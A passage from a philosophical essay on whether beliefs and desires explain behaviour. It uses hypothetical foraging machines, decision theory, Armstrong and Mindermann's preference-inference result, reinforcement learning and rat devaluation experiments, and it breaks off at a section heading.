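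In Zynda's example, the agent's degree of belief is b = 9p + 1, so it runs from 1 for something impossible to 10 for something certain. The forager's 0.8 becomes 8.2 and its 0.2 becomes 2.8. These don't add up as probabilities should, since 8.2 + 2.8 is 11 and certainty is 10. The new rule is to multiply each degree of belief by the utility of the outcome, subtract that utility, and add up the results. After red,

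- going left gives 8.2 × 5 − 5 = 36
- going right gives 2.8 × 10 − 10 = 18

An empty patch has a utility of zero and so adds nothing. Both totals are nine times the original expected utilities of 4 and 2, so the machine makes the same choices.

The formula doesn't have to involve adding. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes a version in which the degree of belief is 10 to the power of p, and the agent raises each degree of belief to the power of the outcome's utility and multiplies the results. After red, the forager's degree of belief in food on the left is about 6.3, so going left scores 6.3⁵, or about 10,000. Going right scores about 1.6¹⁰, or 100, so the machine goes left again. A planner could also store losses and pick the act with the smallest expected loss, and nobody could tell from its choices that it was minimising.

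Zynda's own response was to treat as real only what all these representations share. He argued that they share an ordering, so it can be a fact that an agent thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that it thinks rain twice as likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Suppose people can stake a prize on one of two propositions. Most would have to think harder when choosing between "George W. Bush is an alien" and "Dick Cheney is an alien" than when choosing between "George W. Bush is an alien" and "2 + 2 = 4". The obvious explanation is that their credences are close together in the first pair and far apart in the second, but an ordering alone doesn't include distances.

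### Whether the numbers describe anything inside

Even if a theorem supplied only one set of numbers, those numbers might not describe the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg point out that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of the villain Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain act would do it, but he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, rather than the ones he has now.

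Someone who defines credences and utilities by preferences will deny that this story is possible. Meacham and Weisberg respond with a dilemma. If the definition is meant to capture ordinary beliefs and desires, it implies that people maximise expected utility, which they often don't. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, people also reliably violate some of Savage's conditions. If the definition just introduces new technical terms, it needs no evidence, but it no longer tells us about ordinary beliefs and desires.

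The first half of the dilemma is weaker for machines than for people, because someone could build a machine that meets all of Savage's conditions. The second half still applies, because defining beliefs and desires as whatever numbers fit the choices means returning to the definitional reading of the belief-desire thesis.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected in 2007 that belief doesn't require preference. They imagined a Zen monk who believes that a mountain he sees is Everest, but is indifferent among all things and so wouldn't favour any bet over another. If such a monk is possible, having a credence can't consist in having certain preferences. This is a good case against the definition, but it doesn't help to explain successful behaviour, because a monk with no preferences has no reason to do anything.

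The best realist reply to Zynda, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, is structural realism. On this view, credences and utilities are real psychological quantities that help to cause preferences, but we can write them down in many ways. We can also write lengths in many ways. On an ordinary scale, the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. If we write each length as a power of 10 instead, we multiply the numbers. The rods stay the same, and physicists could rewrite their laws to suit the new numbers.

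On this view, Zynda's 8.2 is another way to write 0.8. Hájek had answered a similar suggestion by saying that Zynda's function is not a probability function by the standard definition. That is true of the function, but a credence is a state of the agent, and two different numbers can describe the same state.

Structural realism needs a way to separate new notation from a new psychology, since otherwise any numbers that gave the right preferences would do. In the simplest case, it requires three things of a conversion from one theory to another:

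- It must preserve which preferences go with which credences and utilities.
- It must leave credences and utilities independent, so that any credences the theory allows can combine with any utilities it allows.
- It must convert each number by a fixed formula that depends on that number alone.

Zynda's conversion passes the test, but the conversion that doubles the worth of charge when the food is on the left fails. It turns a single old utility for charge into two new ones, and no formula that takes only the old utility as input could produce both. So a credence of 0.67 with doubled worths is a different psychology that happens to produce the same preferences.

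Some conversions are less clear. A planner might store 0.9 for food on the left after red and 0.1 for food on the right, but shift extreme probabilities towards the middle before using them. If it treats 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.1 as 0.2, it makes the same choices as the original planner. One could say that it has a credence of 0.9 and an attitude to risk, or that it has a credence of 0.8, of which the stored 0.9 is one part and the shift is the other. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* allows both interpretations.

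Structural realism is a good answer to Zynda, but accepting it means granting that choices can't show whether 0.8 or 0.67 is correct. The difference lies in what causes the choices. For the planner, someone could settle the matter by reading its records. The reply also works only if there are two independent quantities to describe, and the value table doesn't store them separately.

### When everything maximises something

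All these results assume some limit on what the utility function can be about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Amartya, who takes the medium slice of cake when there are small, medium and large slices, but would take the small one if the large slice were missing. If only the size of the slice matters to him, no utility function fits, because the medium slice would have to be both better and worse than the small one. But perhaps he dislikes taking the biggest slice on the plate. Then taking the medium slice has a different outcome when the large one is missing, and his choices make sense.

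This is sensible to say about Amartya, but an observer who is free to assign any utilities can say the same about anything. For example, a foraging machine that goes right after red and left after blue follows the worst possible policy. Yet if those two choices have a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the machine maximises utility perfectly. A stone does too, if lying still has a utility of 1. Meacham and Weisberg complain that such utility is merely what remains of preference once belief is factored out.

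A constant utility function also makes the description trivial. If every outcome has a utility of zero, every act is as good as any other, so whatever the machine does is optimal. Savage excludes this by requiring that the agent not be indifferent among all outcomes. But we can't infer from a record of what a machine did that it meets this requirement, because an indifferent machine could still go left every time.

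People on an internet forum argued about whether the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is a utility maximiser. If someone holds it in the air, its wheels keep spinning as though it were cleaning. One participant called it a rather trivial expected utility maximiser that behaves as though it valued clean rooms. Another answered that it executes a program and doesn't maximise cleanliness, much as people who use condoms follow evolved drives without maximising their number of descendants. An owner added that the Roomba can detect an unusually dirty patch of floor and cleans it more, but can't detect that a room is clean. It stops when its battery runs out or someone turns it off. On this view, a clean room is the goal of the Roomba's designers and users.

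The owner then asked what the Roomba's utility function was, and how its physical parts lead it to choose the act that maximises that function. The defender proposed a function that takes the machine's state and sensory inputs and ranks its possible movements, with the one it actually makes at the top. The owner objected that this just gives a utility of 1 to whatever the machine does. The defender replied that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology, and still useful. But you can use the theorem to work out the length of a side you haven't measured, whereas the defender's function only returns the movement someone has already put at the top of the ranking.

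Two other comments came closer to a useful test. One participant observed that knowing people's motives helps us predict them because they can do so many different things, whereas a thermostat does so few that knowing its motives would add nothing. Another imagined an improved Roomba that works out when someone has lifted it or tampered with it and finds another way to clean the floor. Calling that machine a cleanliness maximiser is a claim about a disposition, because it predicts what the machine will do in circumstances nobody has tried yet and so could turn out to be false.

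### A formal theory of as-if agents

The Roomba's defender was right that it is easy to find a goal for a machine. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which draws on Dennett's idea that an observer can choose to treat a system as an agent. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but not what it prefers, which is less than Savage's theorem assumes.

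To interpret the system, the observer imagines an environment and a success event that may occur at each step. These stand for the system's beliefs and its goal. The imagined environment represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be, so it need not resemble the real one. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

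Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, although it may be trivial. If success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. A stricter standard requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal behaviour in the imagined environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system can meet this standard if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its inputs so far fix what it does next. A system that chooses at random mixes several deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them, so the system's behaviour is not the only optimal one. For a deterministic system, the observer can always imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour immediately makes success impossible.

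All three foragers follow the same deterministic policy, so they have the same permissible interpretations. Even the rule-follower behaves like an agent that believes it will fail forever unless it goes left on red and right on blue. The reversed machine also passes the strict test, so nobody could use that test to identify agents from their behaviour. The numbers in Savage's theorem are at least unique given its assumptions, but here one system can have completely different permissible interpretations.

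McGregor and colleagues also prove that one permissible way to update the attributed beliefs over time is by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose that a system either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, which happens nine times in ten, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which one it is in, and to succeed from then on it needs one act in X and a different act in Y. Only one success counts, so nothing it does in X matters, and it should always choose the act that works in Y. An observer can interpret it as certain that it is in Y, although the evidence favours X nine to one.

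The observer could describe the same behaviour with ordinary updating by redefining success so that it can happen only once. The seemingly strange belief would then be part of the goal, so the behaviour doesn't determine which parts of the description are beliefs and which are desires.

Limits on memory can break even this loose connection between optimal behaviour and belief. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He takes the wrong exit if he always turns off, and misses both if he never does. The best he can do is turn off at random half the time, which gets him the right exit one time in four. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that optimal behaviour under a memory limit can be random, and that however we attribute beliefs and goals to such a driver, the beliefs don't update by their rule.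 An observer could still say what the driver acts as if he believes at each moment, but could not treat those beliefs as updated from earlier ones by that rule.

They acknowledge that their theory doesn't identify which permissible interpretations are natural or useful, and they suspect that this depends on limits on what a system can compute or remember. That seems right, since an interpretation that mentions every movement the system makes is no simpler than a list of the movements.

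### What the pattern can explain

Calling a system a utility maximiser is more informative when someone fixes the payoffs in advance. If only food counts, at its stated values, then the three foragers maximise expected utility and the reversed machine does not. But this only distinguishes optimal behaviour from bad behaviour, so it still doesn't explain why a forager goes left on red.

A utility function fitted to some choices can also predict others. Suppose an observer infers from other choices that going left after red is worth twice as much to the planner as going right, say 4 against 2. If a gate will shut off the left patch 60 per cent of the time, and someone enters this in the planner's records, the observer can predict that the planner will go right, because 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 is less than 2. The same prediction would fail for the value table, as it did when the food on the right became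 worth 25. An observer can tell which machine will switch by examining how each works or by testing it, but not from the choices the two have in common.

The pattern can, however, help to explain what happens to a machine afterwards. A builder may keep a forager because its choices bring in an average of 5.5 per trial, and scrap the reversed machine because its choices bring in 1.75. That would explain why the forager is still running tomorrow. Its internal mechanism, which is different in each of the three machines, sent it left on red today.

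## The disposition to maximise utility, and whether it can cause anything

The planner is disposed to choose whichever act has the highest expected utility according to its own records. This claim is stronger than any claim about its past choices, because it also covers what the planner would do after changes in the foods' worth that nobody ever makes. But many philosophers doubt that dispositions cause anything.

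### The power to cause sleep

In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep. According to Block's *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, a pill is dormitive if it has some property or other that causes sleep. That property is one chemical structure in phenobarbital and another in diazepam, so someone who knows only that a pill is dormitive doesn't know which property causes sleep.

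Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold more generally that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is not itself causally active. In the planner, the basis is the circuit that multiplies probabilities by worths and compares the results. On their view, the circuit's operation on the stored numbers causes the machine to go left after red, and the disposition to maximise has no causal role.

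One could answer that dispositions pass an ordinary test for causes, since the patient would have stayed awake if the pill had not been dormitive. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, accepts this kind of test in other cases. In one, John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty way, and she says hello back and is surprised. Without the jauntiness she would still have replied, but she would not have been surprised, so the jauntiness helped to cause her surprise but not her reply.

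Beebee argues that the test goes wrong when applied to dispositions, because dispositions are too easy to find. In her example, pillowcases on a washing line are disposed to move exactly as they are moving in exactly this wind. If we list that disposition among the causes of their movement, alongside their weight and the way they hang, we count the same cause twice. The same applies to a forager that is "disposed to go left after red".

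The disposition to maximise is less trivial than the dormitive virtue that Molière's doctor attributes to opium, which lets us predict only sleep. It connects the planner's choices with its records, so we can use it to predict what the planner will do when the records change. But a disposition can be useful for prediction without causing anything, so this doesn't answer Prior, Pargetter and Jackson.

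### Beliefs and desires face the same objection

Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who define a mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes. On this view, being in pain means being in some state or other that typically results from bodily damage and typically leads to avoidance and cries of "ouch". A functionalist might say that the planner believes there is food on the left if it is in some state or other that red cues typically produce and that, together with a desire for food, makes it go left. This account of belief has the same form as Block's definition of dormitivity. If the objection shows that dispositions cause nothing, it seems to show that beliefs and desires cause nothing either.

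Beebee accepts this consequence. She invents the property of being a letter-maker, which something has if it is in a state that typically makes letters appear on her screen and that typically results in part from her presence at the computer. Her cat Fang is a letter-maker while standing on the "k" key. Fang's paw puts the "k" on the screen, and Fang's being a letter-maker plays no part in causing it. Beebee thinks that mental properties also play no part in causing things if functionalists are right about them. The events that have these properties can still cause things, as Fang's treading on the key does.

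*Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) defends functional states against a related complaint. Some philosophers argued that beliefs can't cause actions, because the idea of a belief is tied to the idea of the actions it leads to, and causes must be logically independent of their effects. Sayre-McCord replies that this principle doesn't apply to things we pick out by their function, which can be connected to their effects both conceptually and causally. This seems right, because even if "poison" means something that can kill people who take it, a poison can still have killed someone. But Beebee's charge of double counting still stands, since it doesn't depend on a logical connection. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake and he smiles back. Her smile is also an event that is either a smile or an ascent of Everest. Nobody would count that as a second cause of his smile,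 even though his smile doesn't follow logically from it.

A more promising defence of the belief-desire thesis is that a belief is the state that fills the role, not the property of having some state that fills it. David Lewis took this view of mental states in general. The planner's belief would then be the record itself, perhaps a charge in a memory cell, and such charges cause things. But anyone who prefers the maximiser property can likewise identify the disposition to maximise with the circuit that multiplies and compares. The circuit is as real as the records, and an engineer could remove either and leave the other in place.

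Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, defend a version of this for both mental and dispositional properties. A red thing needs nothing more to be coloured, because its being red on this occasion is its being coloured. Likewise, they argue, a particular pill's being dormitive (disposed to cause sleep) is its having a certain chemical structure, so if its having that structure causes sleep, its being dormitive does too.

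Their critics complain that this counts too many things as causes. For example, some putty lying on a wire grid changes shape and slips through a gap, and the same rearrangement of its particles makes it expand. If the change of shape and the expansion are one event, then the expansion caused the putty to slip through the gap, which sounds absurd. Macdonald and Macdonald now accept that a property is not relevant to an effect merely because one of its instances causes that effect, and they add a condition about the patterns in which the property figures.

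The parity reply shows that someone who defines beliefs and desires by their effects can't dismiss the disposition to maximise, as if it were a "power to cause sleep", for being defined by its effect. If they defend beliefs by pointing to whatever fills their role, they must allow the same defence of the disposition. The reply answers an objection to the disposition, but it gives no reason to think that the disposition causes behaviour.

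### Program explanation

Both sides also face the exclusion problem. Whenever the planner has a belief, some physical property of its circuits is enough to produce the behaviour, so the belief seems to have no causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the problem threatens any property that different physical properties can realise, including biological and geological ones. Some philosophers find this reassuring, since nobody wants to conclude that erosion has no effects, while others answer that it only makes the problem bigger.

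Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed one of the best-known responses around 1990. They distinguish causally efficacious properties, which help to produce an effect, from causally relevant properties, which matter to its explanation. Suppose that water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. The momentum of the particular molecules that break the glass is efficacious. The water's temperature is also relevant, because it ensures that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough to break it even if these had not. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the efficacious property. They compare it to a computer program, which ensures that certain things will happen although lower-level mechanical processes produce them.

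Grüne (2014), in *Rational Causes*, applies this idea to preferences in the social sciences. On his account, preferences are causally relevant to behaviour but not efficacious. To want milk is to have some physical property that, in the right conditions, makes you drink white liquids out of suitably shaped containers. That property may be a different kind of brain state in different people, and economists don't need to know which kind a person has. When they learn what a person wanted, they still learn something about the causal history of the person's behaviour. Pettit's version of the claim is that the psychological state makes it more likely that some neural configuration sufficient for the behaviour will be present.

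Papineau had objected that if the same preference can consist in many different physical states, it would be an incredible coincidence for them all to lead to the same behaviour. Grüne replies that there is no puzzle, because we grouped the states together for having that effect. This explains why every state in the group has the effect, but not why the group has so many members. The foragers' history would explain that, because a builder who tried many designs and kept those that found the most food would end up with machines that choose alike but work differently.

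The foragers also show what a program explanation can add. Suppose a technician replaces a planner with a value table, without changing what the foods are worth. The replacement goes left after red, as the planner would have. The disposition they share explains why the swap made no difference, because it ensures that some mechanism will take the machine to the better patch. A description of either mechanism would not explain this.

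Which disposition programs for the behaviour depends on what one wants to explain. The planner's broad disposition, to take the better patch whatever the foods are worth, does little to explain why it went left after red on an ordinary day, because a value table, which lacks that disposition, would have gone left too. The broad disposition explains much more when the food on the right has just become worth 25 and the planner, unlike the value table, has switched to the right.

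Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that Jackson and Pettit's account works only for explanations that appeal to higher-level properties, not higher-order ones. A higher-order property, in the usual sense, is the property of having some other property that meets a condition. Dormitivity is higher-order by Block's definition, and so are mental states as functionalists define them. If Bliss and Fernandez are right, program explanation may work for the boiling water but fail for both beliefs and dispositions.

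These considerations do not support the belief-desire thesis. Neither the disposition to maximise nor a belief defined by its role can causally explain behaviour if that requires an efficacious property, but both can if causal relevance is enough. Accepting such beliefs as causal explanations while rejecting the disposition would mean applying a stricter standard to the disposition.

### Whether beliefs and desires are ever enough

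A more ambitious argument holds that beliefs and desires never explain an action unless something like the disposition is also present. In Sayre-McCord's example of an ordinary explanation, Isolde left her room secretly because she wanted to see her beloved alone, more than she wanted anything that competed with it, and believed that leaving secretly was the best way to do so.

In the early 1960s the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that this explanation is incomplete, because the two statements about Isolde's mind do not imply that she did anything. She might have been too muddled or panicky to put the want and the belief together. Hempel therefore added that Isolde was a rational agent at the time, and that any rational agent in her situation would leave surreptitiously. He regarded rationality as a disposition that people can have or lack, so the explanation has to state that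 Isolde had it. A disposition to choose what best satisfies one's desires, given one's beliefs, is very close to the disposition to maximise expected utility.

Donald Davidson replied that rationality is not a further fact, because we can attribute beliefs and desires to a person only by finding that person largely rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a principle of charity, which tells us to make believers "as rational as possible". If Isolde's supposed desires never influenced what she did, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Anyone who says that she wanted to see her beloved has already said that she is disposed to act accordingly, so on Davidson's view Hempel's extra premise adds nothing.

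Michael Smith sided with Hempel in *The Explanatory Role of Being Rational* (2009). He argued that every explanation of an action involves a desire, a belief about means, and the agent's exercise of a capacity to combine them. People have this capacity to different degrees and don't always use it. Davidson may be right that a creature with beliefs and desires must be rational on the whole, but that doesn't guarantee Isolde was rational this evening.

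Smith has the stronger argument, because Davidson's principle is about a person's whole life and the explanation is about a single act. Philosophers who want psychological laws have to allow for the same gap between a general principle and a single act. A typical candidate in the encyclopedia is that if someone wants x, believes they can get it by doing y, and judges y best all things considered, then, other things being equal, they form the intention to do y and do it. Other things are equal only if the person's reasoning is working.

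Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that people who act for reasons care about acting rationally, but not as a goal on a par with getting fed or paid. He compares this to an honest person's care for integrity, which shows in how the person pursues other goals. His argument gives a reason not to defend the belief-desire thesis by counting rationality as one more desire, the desire to do whatever best satisfies one's other desires.

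The planner example gives a more mechanical reason. Suppose the planner's builder adds the record "taking the act with the highest score is worth 20". To use it, the planner has to add 20 to that act's score, compare the totals and take the act with the highest total. The new record makes no difference unless the planner was already built to do that last step, in which case the record is unnecessary. So whatever makes the planner act on its records can't be just another record.

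The planner is built to choose the option with the higher score, even when it is idle and no process is running. Being built that way is a lasting condition of the machine, just as the contents of its memory are, so it counts as a state. The defender can still say that the thesis is about states and that multiplying and comparing are processes, but needs another reason to exclude the disposition to choose the higher score.

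### A planner that picks the lowest score

The argument is easier to assess with a machine that has the planner's records but not its disposition. Reversing one connection in a planner would make it choose the option with the lower score instead of the higher, without changing the probabilities, the worths or the multiplication.

| Cue | Score for left | Score for right | Original planner | Minimising planner |
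|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 2 | left | right |
| Blue | 1.5 | 7 | right | left |

The minimising planner follows the reversed policy, so it earns 1.75 per trial against the original's 5.5. The two machines store the same numbers. If those numbers are their only beliefs and desires, their beliefs and desires don't explain why one does well and the other badly. The difference is the connection that makes the original a maximiser.

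The defender of beliefs and desires has a good reply. Nothing about the number 10 makes it a desire for food. It counts as one only because of what the machine does with it, and the minimising planner uses its 10 to stay away from the food on the right. So perhaps this planner has a strong aversion to that food. We can rewrite its worths as −5 and −10 and describe it as going with the higher score:

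| Cue | Left | Right | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 × −5 = −4 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | right |
| Blue | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | 0.7 × −10 = −7 | left |

On this reading, the machine is a perfectly good maximiser. It hates food and avoids it as successfully as anything could. The two planners behave differently because they have opposite desires, as we would expect on the belief-desire thesis.

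We cannot decide between the readings by watching where the machine goes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general form of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a paper about machines designed to infer what people want from what they do. They split an account of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a decision rule D, which turns those wants into a policy. An account fits the observed policy π if D(R) = π.

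For any account that fits a policy, one can construct another that fits equally well but attributes exactly opposite wants. Suppose D(R) = π, and let D* be the rule that treats every reward function as D would treat its negative, so that D*(R) = D(−R). Then D*(−R) = D(R) = π. If D is "maximise", D* is "minimise", so a food-loving maximiser has the same policy as a food-hating minimiser.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler account doesn't help, because the second account is longer than the first by little more than two minus signs. Simplicity can even favour absurd accounts. On one, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and it maximises that reward. On another, it wants nothing and simply follows π. Any account that fits must contain enough information to work out the policy, and these two contain hardly anything else, so no sensible account can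 be much simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want also requires assumptions about how they choose, which their behaviour does not supply.

Here it is in doubt whether the agent maximises utility. In the problem with representation theorems, the observer assumed that it does and still couldn't pin down its credences.

The machine's internal workings can provide better evidence. Suppose the planner and the minimising planner both have a loader, which reads the stored worths used for steering and fills the hold with the richer food when there is a choice. The minimising planner keeps away from rich patches, but if someone puts it in a store with both kinds of food, it takes as much of the richer kind as it can carry. If the machine hated food, the same stored 10 would have to represent a loss when it steers and a gain when it loads. It is simpler to say that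 the machine values food and has a fault in its steering.

An intermittent fault would also count against the food-hating reading. If the connection reverses only when the machine gets hotter than 40 degrees, that reading implies that its desires turn into aversions above that temperature while every record in its memory stays the same. Most engineers would look for a loose wire. People ordinarily use this kind of evidence to distinguish someone who wants a bad outcome from someone who makes mistakes, though it doesn't rule out the food-hating reading.

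What the minimising planner shows about the belief-desire thesis depends on what counts as its desires. If its desires are the stored worths, the two planners have the same desires, and the original succeeds partly because of something that is neither a belief nor a desire. The exclusion reading of the thesis is then false. If a stored worth counts as a desire only together with the connection that uses it, the exclusion reading survives, but only because the mechanism that makes the planner a maximiser counts as part of having the desire. The maximiser property is then one ingredient of the belief-desire explanation. Either way, the explanation needs the maximiser property. The example does not threaten the indispensability reading, because neither planner can work without its records.

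### Whether preferences cause choices

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that there is a fact about what the agent wants that its policy doesn't reveal. Many economists would say that there is nothing beyond the policy to reveal. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes the two sides of this dispute. Mentalists hold that to prefer one thing to another is to be in a certain mental state, such as wanting it more or judging it better. Behaviourists about preference hold that it is only a matter of what one chooses or would choose. On the behaviourist view, preferences can't cause choices, because they are just those choices described in another way.

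Dietrich and List are mentalists. They treat preferences, utilities and credences as mental states because these play the roles of desire and belief in explaining what people do. The philosopher Daniel Hausman is also a mentalist. He takes a preference to be an overall comparison that covers everything the person considers relevant.

An example from Grüne shows the appeal of mentalism. Hans visits his grandmother. He is fond of her, and he also hopes to inherit a large share of her money. Either motive would make the visit reasonable, but perhaps only one of them moved him this time. If saying that Hans prefers visiting to staying at home means only that he visits, it leaves his motive open. His motive matters, partly because it affects whether he would still visit if she gave her money away. A behaviourist can include that hypothetical choice in the description of Hans's preferences. But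 then it is natural to ask why he would choose that way, and the answer seems to involve his state of mind.

Thoma thinks that even people who want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should side with the behaviourists. We ordinarily explain why someone drinks from a mug by their simple desire to drink some coffee. Decision theory, however, needs preferences between options that include everything the person cares about, such as drinking coffee in the morning when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate mental state about each such detailed option, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. On her view, the simple desires explain what people do, and a model of someone's preferences can help us work out what those desires are without treating the preferences themselves as mental states.

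She adds that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after long calculation. Researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are patterns in choice, the same theory can cover all these cases, whatever internal processes produce the choices. Mentalists have to restrict it to creatures that plausibly have the right mental states.

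Thoma's behaviourism is limited. She grants that a model has to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes or perceives about them. Otherwise, someone who stops drinking from the mug on learning that it contains tea would seem to have contradicted themselves. So her account still needs belief-like states. She also doesn't deny that desires cause actions. She objects only to counting every preference in a model as another mental cause.

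That objection is persuasive for people, and it also fits the planner. After red, the planner prefers going left to going right, but it has no lasting record of this preference. It calculates the 4 and the 2 when it needs them from its records of the probabilities and the worths, which are the better candidates for standing causes. The value table, by contrast, stores the 4 and the 2 and very little else, so something close to the preference itself is in the machine and guides its behaviour.

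Guala holds that preferences are dispositions which can have several causes, and this view suits this variety better than mentalism or strict behaviourism does. All three foragers prefer the left after red in his sense. If program explanation works for dispositions, that shared preference helps to explain why they go left, even though a calculation produces the movement in the planner, a comparison of two stored numbers produces it in the value table, and a bare rule produces it in the rule-follower.

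## States that merge belief with desire, and states that are neither

The value table and the rule-follower have no obvious beliefs or desires, yet they forage as well as the planner. So far, a builder has given them the right numbers and rules. A defender of the belief-desire thesis could therefore say that the builder had beliefs about where the food was and wanted the machines to find it, so the builder's beliefs and desires explain their success. This reply is much weaker if a machine can acquire the numbers or rules by itself. Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards which acts to choose, has produced simple methods for doing so.

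### Learning action values

In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways of learning from experience. A model-free learner adjusts its values directly, using the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it predicted. A model-based learner builds a model of how one situation leads to another and uses the model to work out what to do.

Daw (2016) gives the usual model-free rule:

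new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience changes the value. Suppose the forager starts with a value of 0 for going left after red, and α is 0.2.

- It goes left and finds food worth 5. The value becomes 0 + 0.2 × (5 − 0) = 1.
- It goes left again and finds food again. The value becomes 1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8.
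- On the third trip the patch is empty. The value becomes 1.8 + 0.2 × (0 − 1.8) = 1.44.

After many trips, the value keeps fluctuating around 4. When it is at 4, a trip that finds food raises it by 0.2 and an empty trip lowers it by 0.8. Trips that find food are four times as common as empty ones, so the rises and falls cancel out on average. The machine never records how often it finds food or what the food is worth.

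The machine also has to try both patches to learn what each one yields. In Daw's version, the probability of choosing an act is proportional to exp(β × value), so a higher β makes the machine choose the higher-valued act more often. With β at 1 and values of 4 for left and 2 for right, it goes left 88 per cent of the time. Once it has learned, it can always take the act with the larger value, and it is then the value table.

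### Learning a policy without values

A machine can learn what to do without storing any values. Suppose that for each cue it stores only the probability that it will go left. Whenever an act brings a reward, the machine raises that act's probability by a fraction of the gap between that probability and 1. The fraction is 0.02 times the reward.

After red, the machine's probability of going left might start at 0.5. If it goes left and finds food worth 5, that probability moves a tenth of the way to 1, rising to 0.55. If it next goes right and finds food worth 10, its probability of going right moves a fifth of the way to 1, from 0.45 to 0.56, and its probability of going left falls to 0.44. Going left after red brings in an average of 4 per trip, against 2 for going right. Over many trials with small enough steps, the machine will therefore almost always learn the rule-follower's rule and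 go left on nearly every red cue.

Its final probability would be close to 1 whether the payoff for going left was 4 or 40, whereas the 4 in the value table at least carries information about that payoff.

### When a food becomes worthless

We can tell these designs apart by changing what a food is worth. Suppose the food on the right spoils and becomes worthless. After a blue cue, going left is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and going right is worth 0.7 × 0 = 0. Once the planner's record includes the new worth, the planner goes left at the next blue cue.

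The value table still holds 7 for going right and 1.5 for going left, so the system goes right. If it is still learning, with α at 0.2, each unrewarded trip lowers the value of going right by a fifth. After seven such trips the value is 1.47, and the system switches to going left. The policy learner is slower still, because a reward of zero doesn't change its probabilities. If it has learned to go right after 99 per cent of blue cues, it can improve only on the one trip in a hundred when it happens to go left and finds food.

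All three machines eventually go left if they keep learning. To find out which kind of machine she has, an experimenter must therefore watch what it does before it has got the worthless food by going right.

### Rats and spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran this test on rats. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and got a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats had worked for sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

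Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Any learner, including one that uses a value table, would gradually press less, so a decline alone would prove nothing. But rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Animals acting from a value table would have pressed the lever equally in both groups, since neither group had yet pressed it and got a food they disliked. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that an animal can pass the test only if it knows what the act produces and can evaluate that product by its present needs. The first requirement is close to having a belief, and the second is close to having a desire.

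The planner changes its plan only when someone enters the new value, and rats may have a similar limitation. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose and then became ill once. They pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test. It seems they had to taste it to learn that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla then found, however, that rats could press less without the second taste.

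Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement with a task in which rats had to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats had an injection that made them ill straight after drinking the sucrose, and eight others had it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the first group did less of the later act but just as much of the earlier one. In a second experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier act but not the later one. So the earlier act depended on a value that the rats had to learn by experience, whereas the later one seems to have depended on a more automatic association between food and place or act. Two different mechanisms may therefore control a single short sequence, and only one of them looks much like the planner's.

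### Overtraining

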